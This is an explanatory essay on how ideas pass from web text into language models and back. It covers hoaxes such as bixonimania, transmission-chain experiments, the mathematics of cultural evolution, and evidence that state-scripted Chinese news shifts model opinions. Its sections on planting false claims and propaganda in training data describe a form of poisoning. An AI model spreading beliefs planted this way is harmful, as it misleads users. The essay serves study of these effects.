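# How persuasive ideas spread into and through language models

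## Language models and the study of how ideas spread

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Developers train it on a very large body of text, most of it from the public web. People ask it questions and publish some of what it writes, which adds to the web text that developers will use to train later models. Ideas therefore pass from the web into models and from models back to the web. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how beliefs, stories and practices change as people learn them from one another, have begun to track this exchange.

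### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They made the hoax easy to spot. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name translates to "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper said outright that its contents were made up. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. Some answers mentioned the disease when the user had asked only about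 discoloured eyelids.

In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra repeated the idea in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes. They listed bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. It is unclear whether a chatbot led them to it. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. By then it had been on the open web, where developers gather training text, for sixteen months. It is hard to check whether the paper reached any particular training set, because most developers keep theirs secret.

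A nonsense phrase shows that last step more clearly. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s. Scanning software had read across a column break and joined "vegetative" to "electron". The researchers gave a series of models snippets of the original papers to continue. The early models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. From what outsiders know of each model's training data, the researchers concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

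By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 scientific papers. Retraction Watch (2025) found that the senior author of one was an editor at the publisher Elsevier. Elsevier first said it was "content" with the wording but later issued a correction. The evidence that models put the phrase into the newer papers is circumstantial. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as one would expect if they did, but two Iranian papers had already used it in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

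An idea can also drop out of this loop. A developer's filter may discard the page that contains it, a search engine may rank the page too low for anyone to see, or a reader may not repeat the idea. After the journal *Nature* reported the bixonimania hoax in April 2026, several chatbots began to give corrected answers.

### How text gets into a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that together determine the probability it gives to every possible next word. The developer sets them in pretraining by having the model predict each word of the training text in turn and adjusting the weights to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. It doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if many pages repeat a falsehood in similar words, training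 makes those words more probable just as it would for a fact.

In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on sample conversations and on judgements of its answers, until it responds like an assistant instead of continuing the text it receives. According to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), tens of thousands of people supply these judgements. If they happen to prefer answers with or without a particular idea, the model can come to express that idea more or less often, even if no one had it in mind.

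After that the weights normally stay fixed, and new material reaches the model only through its context, which is the instructions, questions and documents it has when it answers. The part the user writes is the prompt. With retrieval, software searches the web or a document store and adds what it finds to the context. An agent is a model that runs over many steps with tools and files, often in contact with other agents. Many agents keep notes in memory files, which the software loads into the context in a later session.

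| Where the idea comes in | What it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The weights | As long as the model is in use; it can return in successors that learn from the same archives |
| Post-training examples and ratings | The weights | As long as the model is in use, unless further training reverses it |
| Prompt and conversation | The context only | Until the conversation ends |
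| A retrieved page | The context only | Until the conversation ends, though the next search may find the page again |
| An agent's memory file | A file outside the model | Until a person or an agent edits or deletes it |

These routes overlap. For example, when a company trains its next model on saved conversations, a remark from one of them can affect the new model's weights. The routes are also easy to confuse. Copilot and Gemini were describing bixonimania within weeks of the first blog post, and pretraining a new model takes months, so retrieval is the more likely explanation for those early answers.

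The same doubt applies to a better-known case. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce to hold the cheese on, advice that came from an eleven-year-old joke on the forum Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article to support adding an eighth of a cup of glue. Jan Kulveit's essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* presents this as a loop through training data. But a system that cites a recent article has probably just looked it up, and in that case taking the article down would end the loop.

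### What it takes for a model to believe something

A model's belief, in the behavioural sense, is a claim that the model asserts and acts on consistently across wordings and tasks. The term implies nothing about inner experience. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of belief. Models usually pick their words at random in proportion to the probabilities, so if a model asserts a claim in three runs out of ten, about three in ten people who ask once will see it assert the claim. The claim may also have come from the context, such as a retrieved page or the question itself. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues report in *Machine Culture* (2023) that language models pick up a tendency to repeat users' stated views from human text alone, before anyone has rated an answer.

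A better test turns retrieval off, asks many times in different words, and includes tasks where the claim matters but the prompt does not mention it. Asking a model to diagnose sore eyes is more informative than asking "What is bixonimania?", because the second question already names the condition. By this standard, the experiment of Snoswell and colleagues shows that GPT-3 had stored the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", but not whether the model would have recommended the technique to someone choosing a microscope.

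### Variation, transmission and selection

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines culture as any information that people learn socially, from skills and norms to languages. A cultural variant is one version of an idea, story, phrase or practice that can pass from one mind, text or model to another. Culture evolves when variants differ (variation), learners acquire them from others (transmission), and some become more common because people or machines copy, publish or keep them more than the rest (selection). Variants also become common or rare through chance in copying alone, which is called drift.

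People copy selectively. One reason is content bias, a tendency to notice, keep or pass on some kinds of content more than others, which favors emotionally charged material and news about social relationships. Other biases depend on who holds an idea. People may conform to the majority, or copy those with prestige, such as politicians and celebrities, even on matters where that prestige is irrelevant. A professional layout and a list of references give a preprint some of the same prestige. Osmanovic Thunström has said that she did not expect anyone to take preprints, which she calls academia's tabloids, so seriously.

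Researchers who study cultural evolution disagree about what happens when an idea passes from one person to another. In 1976, the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that culture has a counterpart to the gene, which he called the meme. His examples include tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots. He argued that memes are replicators, which pass from mind to mind in faithful copies, and that the ones that leave the most copies prevail. The idea became popular, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023), it never became well established among scientists.

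The best-known objection comes from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, whose *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) points out that one item can cause another, nearly identical one without any inheritance of the kind memetics requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a sponge cake. A guest eats a slice, goes home and bakes one much like it from a recipe the guest already knew. Tasting the cake prompted the baking but supplied none of the instructions. Sperber holds that most cultural learning resembles this, with people inferring what they can from a trace of the original and rebuilding the rest from what is already in their heads.

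If many people rebuild an idea in the same way, their versions converge. An attractor is a form that an idea moves towards over many retellings, wherever it began. It need not be appealing. If an engineering problem has only a few workable solutions, people will keep arriving at them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a consequence that memetics has trouble with. A folktale can change at every telling and still look stable across a population, as long as the changes pull towards one canonical version.

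The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Scott-Phillips, an advocate of attraction, grants that mainstream theorists also accept reconstruction but leave it out of their models because they think it matters less. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) treat selection as a special form of attraction. On the other side, the philosopher Daniel Dennett would count a practice as a meme if successive versions resemble each other closely enough, however the resemblance comes about. The two camps still disagree about which process explains more. Attraction accounts well for regularities across unconnected societies, such as those in colour words, while selection among faithful copies accounts better for tools that improve over generations.

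Language models appear to do both. Apart from the Farsi slip, nobody would arrive at "vegetative electron microscopy" from general knowledge, so its spread must be mostly copying. With bixonimania, models copied the name exactly but changed the description, dropping the Starship Enterprise and the admission of fabrication. What was left reads like any entry in a medical reference work. So does the sentence in Banchhor and colleagues, including its remark that further research is underway. A learner that has seen many descriptions of diseases will tend to make a spoof disease sound ordinary, so a hoaxer's disclaimers may offer little protection once others begin to paraphrase the hoax.

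### Participants in culture, or a technology for it

Standard definitions of culture used to exclude machines. In 2005, the biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd defined culture as information that individuals acquire "from other members of their species". Brinkmann and colleagues use the broader phrase "from other individuals" and argue that machines now take part in cultural variation, transmission and selection. They call the result machine culture.

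Brinkmann and colleagues' best evidence on variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it had calculated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. The quality of professional players' decisions had been almost flat since 1950, but it then rose abruptly, and some of the improvement came from moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had made. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaGo, which found new moves by playing against itself, with language models, which mainly learn to reproduce what people have written. For language models, they base their claim about variation on recombination, which means joining ideas from communities that seldom read each other's work.

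The case for transmission and selection is more direct. Chatbots answer questions that people once took to teachers and books, and they carry over biases from their training text, including a bias towards negative and threatening information. Recommendation systems select what people see. Human raters, in turn, select which of a model's habits survive post-training. Brinkmann and colleagues conjecture that raters will favour stories that suit human intuition, and that post-training could therefore produce highly believable myths, but they have not measured this.

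Later work has taken up the framework. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the same three-part scheme, and *Human--LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) treats people and models as one mixed population whose members learn from each other. In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) adds that ideas usually spread together with other ideas. For example, people in the United States who believe in man-made climate change also tend to support gun regulation, though neither view implies the other. Jansson attributes part of language models' success to how well they capture such pairings. If he is right, a model that picks up one idea may also pick up the ideas that usually accompany it.

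Farrell and colleagues agree that models will change culture, perhaps as much as print did, but deny that models participate in it. They class large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, as a technology through which people use what other people know. A model compresses a library and loses most of the detail, much as a market price reduces countless facts about supply and demand to one number. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about what is common in the training text and least accurate about what is rare, which could make culture more uniform. Agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals, and they judged that the systems of early 2025 were very far from doing so. That judgement was about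 particular systems, and it is harder to defend for AI agents that run for many steps with tools and memory.

The disagreement is about where to look for an explanation when an idea changes as it passes through a model. If models are purely a technology, the explanation should lie in what people wrote, what developers collected, and how raters voted. If models are also participants, groups of them should be able to start conventions and pass them on without a person supplying the content. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports similar behavior. Groups of models developed their own languages, newly arrived agents learned them, and weaker models could learn languages that only stronger ones could invent. The paper concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on the innovations of the last. Because human researchers set up the interactions,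 the result shows that models can create and pass on languages, but it is little evidence of how often they do so outside the laboratory.

Kulveit's essay argues that ideas that destroy their carriers have always stopped spreading, and that this limit weakens once ideas can spread among machines. In 1856, for example, a prophecy led the Xhosa people of southern Africa to kill some 400,000 cattle; about 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out with the community that had held it. One reader objected that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa minds to survive, yet they have not evolved to harm the Xhosa. Another replied that ideas free of this limit should tend neither to protect people nor to harm them. The second reader's view is more defensible, but it still means losing a safeguard. How much that matters depends on how far ideas can spread among models without people passing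 them along.

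## What happens to an idea as it is copied and retold

An idea can become common in several ways. Suppose there are two versions of a story about a man who picks up an old woman's bag. In version A he is helping her, and in version B he is stealing it. Version B might become more common because people share it more often, because people who heard A tend to retell it as B, or because listeners who are unsure what happened tend to assume theft. Researchers in cultural evolution have a simple mathematical model for each case, which helps to tell them apart. Since 2023 they have run experiments that show how well these models fit text passed through chatbots.

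### Selection

Let p be the share of all copies that are version B. If people copy B at w times the rate at which they copy A, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p × w / (wp + 1 − p)

The part in brackets is the average copying rate, so each generation multiplies p by B's copying rate divided by the average. Suppose that B has a 20% advantage (w = 1.2) and starts at 1%. After one generation it is still only at 1.2%. But each generation also multiplies the ratio of B copies to A copies by 1.2. That ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches about 38 to 99 after 20 generations, which gives B a share of 28%. B passes 50% in generation 26 and 90% in generation 38.

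The advantage can come from readers, search rankings or developers' filters. Selection works only on versions that already exist, so if p is zero it stays zero. The equation also assumes a large population. In a small one, drift often removes a rare version even if it has an advantage.

### Attraction

Now suppose that nobody favours either version and every teller has exactly one listener, but retelling is unreliable. A turns into B with probability 0.2, and B turns into A with probability 0.05. If B's share is p, its share after one more retelling is

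p′ = 0.95p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.75p

If everyone starts with A, B's share rises to 20%, 35% and 46% over the first three retellings and reaches 75% after ten. If everyone starts with B, its share falls to 95%, then 91%, and is 81% after ten retellings. In both cases the share approaches 80%. At 80%, 5% of the B tellers and 20% of the A tellers switch at each retelling, which is 4% of the population in each direction, so the share stops changing.

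Mathematicians call a process like this a Markov chain, because the next state depends only on the present one. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives the general result for two states. B's final share is the chance of A turning into B divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of B turning into A, here 0.2/0.25. Each retelling multiplies the gap between B's current share and its final share by one minus that sum, here 0.75. If both chances are zero, the starting version never changes, and if both are one, the story switches versions at every retelling.

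The 80% describes a population. A single line of tellers keeps switching between A and B, staying with B for 20 retellings on average and with A for 5. Someone following one line could see a long stable period and then a sudden change, even though nothing about the tellers had changed.

Selection can favour one version of an idea while attraction favours another. Suppose that retelling still favours B, but people now copy A 20% more often. A's share rises from 20% to only about 32%. If both error rates in retelling were divided by 100, the same 20% advantage would take A's share to about 99%. Much of the disagreement between the followers of Dawkins and those of Sperber therefore depends on how often an idea changes when someone passes it on, which can be measured.

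### Learners who learn from learners

Griffiths and Kalish derive the chances of change, which the attraction model takes as given, from how people learn. In their model, each learner receives data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what produced it, and produces new data for the next. They had languages in mind, but the model also applies to the bag story, where each listener hears one short account, decides whether the man was a thief, and tells the next person.

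The listener begins with a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before hearing anything. Let the prior for theft be 80%. Let one account in ten be misleading, in the sense that it suggests the reading that the teller does not hold. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability after hearing the account:

P(hypothesis | account) = P(account | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(account)

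If an account suggests helping, theft has a weight of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and helping has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The posterior probability of theft is therefore 0.08/0.26, or 31%. If the account suggests theft, that probability is 97%.

The outcome depends on how listeners turn these probabilities into a belief. Suppose first that they sample, so that a listener with a posterior of 31% comes to believe in theft 31% of the time. People often behave like this in learning experiments. A listener whose teller believed in helping then comes to believe in theft with probability 0.37, and the opposite switch has probability 0.09. This is the attraction model with different numbers, and the share of believers in theft settles at 0.37/(0.37 + 0.09), or 80%, which is the same as the prior.

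Griffiths and Kalish prove that this is no coincidence. If the tellers' beliefs already match the prior, their accounts occur as often as listeners would expect, and averaging the posteriors over those accounts gives back the prior, so the chain stays there. The chain will also converge to the prior from any starting point, as long as any belief can eventually lead to any other and the chain does not go round in a fixed cycle. Intuitively, this is because what happened to the old woman enters the chain only once, at the start, but every listener applies the prior again. More accurate accounts only slow the convergence. With 10% misleading accounts, each listener roughly halves the remaining distance to 80%, and with 30%, each listener removes about nine tenths of it.

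The result changes if listeners always adopt the more probable reading:

| Misleading accounts | Believers in theft if listeners sample | Believers in theft if listeners pick the more probable reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 30% | 80% | 100% |

If 10% of accounts are misleading, a listener who hears that the man was helping finds theft less likely than not and rejects it. Everyone then believes whatever they hear, and because errors are equally common in both directions, the prior has no effect on the long-run result. If 30% are misleading, theft is still 63% likely after an account that suggests helping, so everyone believes in theft permanently. The switch comes when the error rate passes 20%, the prior probability that he was helping. Learners of this kind can therefore erase a bias or make it universal, depending on how accurate their information is. In chains that mix learners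 with different priors, the stronger biases win, according to *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a study of language change.

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to mean everything that makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, including past experience and limits on memory, not just inborn tendencies. A language model's nearest equivalent is its trained weights together with the instruction it receives. The analogy is loose because nobody has shown that models represent hypotheses and update them by Bayes' rule.

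Still, models have settings that resemble the two kinds of learner. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word. Sampling, the usual method, sometimes picks less probable words, and a setting called temperature controls how often. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four small models rephrase the first sentences of 450 books, film scripts and news articles 50 times in a row. Under greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a sentence that no longer changed, or alternated between a few. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", like the flipping case of the two-state chain. Given the same sentence, Llama-3.1-8B alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". Under sampling, chains produced many more distinct sentences before repeating.

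When Geng and colleagues alternated between two models or several instructions, the outputs varied more, but some sentences still came back. When the text was a whole paragraph, it rarely repeated exactly, though individual sentences often did. But these attractors are wordings, and a chain can alternate forever between two wordings of the same idea.

### Five experiments with an early ChatGPT

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) reported the first well-known test of whether models favour particular content. A transmission chain is a laboratory version of the game of telephone, in which each person passes on what the last one said. Psychologists have used it since the 1930s to find out which parts of a story survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave the materials from five such studies with people to the 9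 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to summarise each text, making it shorter and leaving things out if necessary, then to do the same with its own summary. Each experiment had five chains, generally of three steps. They registered their predictions in advance.

| Material | What ChatGPT kept more of | Difference in share kept |
|---|---|---|
| A couple invite the husband's boss to dinner | Details that fit gender stereotypes, over those that do not | 6 points |
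| A girl flies to Australia | Negative events, over positive ones | 12 points |
| A student's day | Social information such as an affair, over waking late or the weather | 32 points |
| Reports on products such as a running shoe | Threats such as sprained ankles, over other statements | 52 points |
| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social and biologically strange details, over other kinds | 8 points |

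All five results are in the same direction as those with people. ChatGPT mostly interpreted ambiguous details negatively, as people had. One such detail is in the story about the flight, where a man takes an old woman's bag for no stated reason.

ChatGPT, however, kept more gossip than ordinary social information, while people had kept both equally well. In the dinner story, people had at first remembered more of the details that broke the stereotype, and only later in the chain did they keep more of the details that fit it. ChatGPT favoured the stereotype from the first summary. Acerbi and Stubbersfield explain these differences by where the bias comes from. In people, it can come from attention, memory or the choice of what to tell, and these can favour different details. A model's bias comes only from its training, and the training text was produced by generations of people who kept what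 interested them.

The experiments were small and used only a few stories. Five chains from one model reading the same story show that the model treats that story consistently, but they are weak evidence about other stories. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so the rest of each chain added little. This also makes the finding more relevant to everyday use, since people usually ask for one summary.

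### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for effects that appear only after many steps. They used six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and two each from the Llama 3 and Mistral families) and started from 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Each chain had one of three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. They ran five 50-step chains for every combination of model, task and starting text, 1,800 in all. Software scored the text at every step for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

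To find attractors, they plotted each property at the end of the chain against its value in the original text and fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is close to one, the original text still determines the result, and if it is close to zero, chains end up at the same average value wherever they began. Applying the line repeatedly leads to I/(1 − s), which they call the attractor's position. They define the attractor's strength as 1 − |s|. The attraction model above has the same form, with I = 0.2 and s = 0.75, so the position is 0.8 and the strength for a single retelling is 0.25.

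Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost nothing. It was stronger when models continued a text than when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. One of the starting texts is an angry message to a former friend who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the writer was still ending the friendship and accusing the other person of arrogance. The inspiration chain had become advice about authentic relationships, and the continuation chain had become a eulogy for a friend, with the line "you will never be forgotten".

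Tasks differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also tested one model with instructions to make anything from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom again meant stronger attractors, except for length. Raising the temperature of Llama3-8B also strengthened attraction when the model was rephrasing or taking inspiration, but not when it was continuing a text, perhaps because that task was already so open. The pattern makes sense if the text and the instruction act as evidence and the model's habits act as a prior, since a prior has more influence when the evidence is weaker.

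The word "strength" can mislead here. A slope of zero means that the end of the chain does not depend on the beginning, but this would also be true if the endings were scattered at random. For the two Llama models, positivity split into two clusters, and a single straight line can put the attractor between them, where there are few texts. In the continuation task, each model passes on only the text it added, so the original words are gone after one step. This alone would make the start matter less.

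There is stronger evidence that the texts usually had a different spread of properties after many steps than after one, especially in the freer tasks. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B was less toxic than Llama3-8B after the first step but more toxic by the ninth. A developer who tests single answers could therefore choose the wrong model for a system in which models rewrite one another's work. Post-training may partly explain these changes, since comparisons of models before and after it showed that it strengthened the pull away from toxicity but weakened the pull toward a particular reading difficulty. Chains that mixed Llama and Mistral often, but not always, ended up between the two models' own attractors.

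A single chain cannot show selection between texts, because every text has exactly one successor. Selection requires a model to receive several texts and pass on only some of them. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) simulated groups of ten agents that read their neighbours' stories and combined the two they preferred. Over ten generations the stories in a group became more alike, fastest when every agent could read every other, more slowly in two loosely connected cliques, and slowest in a ring. When agents had to pick one story and repeat it, the group also became uniform, but its stories stayed close to the first generation's, as one would expect from copying without transformation. The simulations used one small model, with five runs for each setting, and the paper calls its results preliminary. They also cannot show whether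 the winning stories spread because of some advantage or by chance.

### Longer chains and newer models

Later studies extend these experiments, though none of those below repeats Acerbi and Stubbersfield's tests with the original stories. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) sent texts through chains of translations and back into English. Errors built up faster when the chain included more languages and models, but a low temperature and a restrictive instruction limited them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) also shows that the prompt can affect how accurately a model copies. In an earlier experiment, 15 agents passed on a rumour with surprising accuracy, but they had been told to be "as accurate as possible" or something similar. Without that instruction, the rumour changed significantly faster.

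The largest of the newer studies is *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026). They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each condition, using Gemini 3.0 Flash and telling each agent to share the important parts of a message with the next. In one experiment they tracked 26 details of a made-up news report about a city renovating its libraries. About nine survived, most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the text shrank from 195 words to about 50. The name of the city survived in every chain. Expressions of doubt, such as a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase", typically disappeared after a step or two.

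Their clearest evidence of attraction comes from ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. All ten had the same factual content but expressed different degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a 0-to-10 scale of certainty, they began between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 steps all were close to 4.4. Selection among existing texts could not produce this, because each chain contained only one text, and that text changed. A Bayesian would interpret 4.4 as the model's prior for how certain a passage about sweeteners will sound. All ten texts were about the same subject, so it is unknown whether texts on other subjects would settle at the same level.

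*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) also studies certainty in rewriting, and finds that lowering the temperature does not remove the distortion. This contrasts with the translation chains. A lower temperature makes a model stick to its most probable words, which should make random errors rarer but should not remove a tendency present in those words. When models repeated the same rewriting task, certainty sometimes stabilised and sometimes kept moving in one direction.

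The newer results on emotion are the hardest to reconcile with those from 2023. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts announcing the same change of job, each with a different emotion, and had another model judge which emotion remained after 100 steps. The judge still recognised anxiety in 96% of chains, anger in 94% and joy in 89%, but hope in only 32% and disgust in 4%. The three negative posts became less negative, while the two positive ones hardly changed. A final instruction to share the message with a human reader then affected anxiety more than the previous 100 steps had. Only 27% of the anxious posts still read as anxious, and most of the others now read as hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that basic emotions survive better than complex ones, but they used only one post per emotion, so the wording of those posts could explain the differences instead.

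### A preference, or a by-product of shortening?

ChatGPT kept bad news when summarizing stories in 2023, while Gemini softened it in a different task in 2026. Both the model and the task changed, and the change of task raises a doubt about the earlier result. A summary has to leave things out, and ChatGPT may have kept negative events because they usually matter more to the plot, rather than because of a general preference for negative content. If so, longer summaries would remove most of the bias. A general preference should also appear in tasks that don't require leaving anything out.

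Acerbi and Stubbersfield's largest effect is the easiest to explain without assuming a preference. Their product reports were meant to help a friend decide whether to buy the product, and a sensible summary for that reader would keep the warning about sprained ankles and drop the remark about smelly fabric. ChatGPT's treatment of the old woman's bag is harder to explain this way. A summary can mention or omit an ambiguous event without saying whether the man was a thief. ChatGPT added that information, so at least this part of the negativity bias is a transformation rather than a loss.

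In free writing, by contrast, models seem to favour positive content. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) compared stories by people with stories by GPT-4. Plots of steady decline made up 14.6% of the human stories but 1.3% of GPT-4's, while plots of steady rise made up 4.4% of the human stories and 13% of GPT-4's. The paper suggests that post-training pushes models towards a positive tone. Perez and colleagues' results fit this, since their models kept the original spread of positivity fairly well when rephrasing but became more positive in the two freer tasks. A model's bias for or against negative content therefore depends on the task, and the same model might keep a disaster when it summarises a news report but avoid one when it invents a story.

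One way to separate the explanations is to send each idea through a chain alone and then with rivals. Ghafouri and Ferrara did this with arguments about two disputes, over apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and over a controversial speaker at a university. For each dispute, they wrote two arguments they expected people to find strong and two weaker ones, then measured how many of eight key concepts from each argument survived. When all four arguments shared a text, the strong ones kept 25% of their concepts and the weak ones 14%. When each went through the chain alone, the gap for housing shrank from about 8 points to 4, and the 13-point gap for the speaker disappeared. Whether an argument was for or against the proposal made little difference.

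This looks like selection under a shortage of space. On their own, the strong arguments were slightly easier to pass on in one dispute and no easier in the other, but the model kept them more often than the weak ones when it could not keep everything. The appeal to free speech, one of the strong arguments, survived more often alongside other arguments (27%) than alone (18%), which simple crowding would not explain. The evidence is weaker than the number of chains suggests because there were only eight arguments. Across them, the difference in how much competition reduced the survival of weak and strong arguments was not statistically significant. The chains also shortened the texts in both conditions, so the comparison shows the effect of competition but cannot entirely remove the effect of compression.

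The disgusted job announcement contained both complaints about the old employer and news of a new job in a new city. After 100 steps, 61% of its descendants read as hopeful. The model may have dropped the complaints rather than added hope, since the remaining news would sound hopeful by itself.

A better test would vary the length of the output directly. A researcher could write many pairs of stories in which the same event, in the same place and equally important to the plot, turns out well in one and badly in the other. Models would then retell each story at half its length, its original length and twice its length. If negative details survive better only in the short versions, shortening is the likely cause. If they also survive better at full length, or if the long versions contain new misfortunes, the model is favouring the negative content itself. Ambiguous details like the bag would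 help at every length, because they show whether a model tends towards a good or bad interpretation when the text favours neither.

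## How published text shapes a model's opinions

A model has a default answer to most political questions, the one it tends to give before anyone argues with it or shows it a web page. That answer depends heavily on what people have published about the subject, and governments publish a great deal. In 2026 researchers found that public training data contained text the Chinese state had scripted for newspapers, and they found signs that this text had influenced the answers of commercial chatbots. Other researchers have tested whether text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly.

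### From frequency to default answer

The pretraining penalty, −log p, pushes a model to match frequencies. Suppose that 70% of the passages about a certain parliament go on to praise it and 30% go on to criticise it. If the model gives praise a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

If 70 of 100 training texts about a parliament praise it and the rest don't, the training loss is lowest when the model gives praise a probability of 0.7, so the model learns to praise the parliament about seven times in ten. The model learns the same rate whether 70 writers praised the parliament independently or 70 websites copied one press office. Developers usually remove exact duplicates, but lightly edited copies can survive.

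Framing works the same way. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Russian state outlet's report that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian outlet's report that Russia "annexed" it. A model learns how often each verb appears. If it always picks the more probable one, users can end up seeing only that framing, even if it had just a modest majority in the training text.

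The probabilities also depend on the language of the question, because it is part of the context. Suppose that 90% of the Chinese passages about the parliament are favourable but only 40% of the English ones, and that there are twenty times as many English passages. A model that ignored language would praise the parliament 42% of the time in both languages. A model that learned each language separately would praise it 90% of the time in Chinese and 40% in English. Real models fall somewhere in between. They read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and what they learn in one language carries over more to languages that share many of its tokens. Chinese shares more tokens with Japanese than with English, so more carries over from Chinese to Japanese.

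### State media, from newspaper to chatbot

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports the most thorough test of whether a government can shift these defaults. The researchers started with two collections of Chinese text: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

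The first of six studies searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. Of its 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long sequences of words with the state's articles, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so the wording had spread well beyond them.

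In the second study, Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised the same material. They gave five models the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which was at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The text was therefore very probably in their training data, but this does not show whether it changed their opinions.

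The third study is the only one that changed the training text and measured the result. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every copy then received the same English post-training. GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable than those of a model trained without the extra Chinese text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less, so neither the language nor the subject matter can explain the whole effect. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while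 the one trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still called it an autocracy.

This is good causal evidence for one small model, but it is less informative about the size of the effect in commercial models. The 80% is how often the answer became friendlier, not how much friendlier it became, and the model read the state's articles near the end of training, when text tends to have the most influence on the weights. The experiment also only added text, and none of the six studies separates the effect of adding text from the effect of removing it through censorship.

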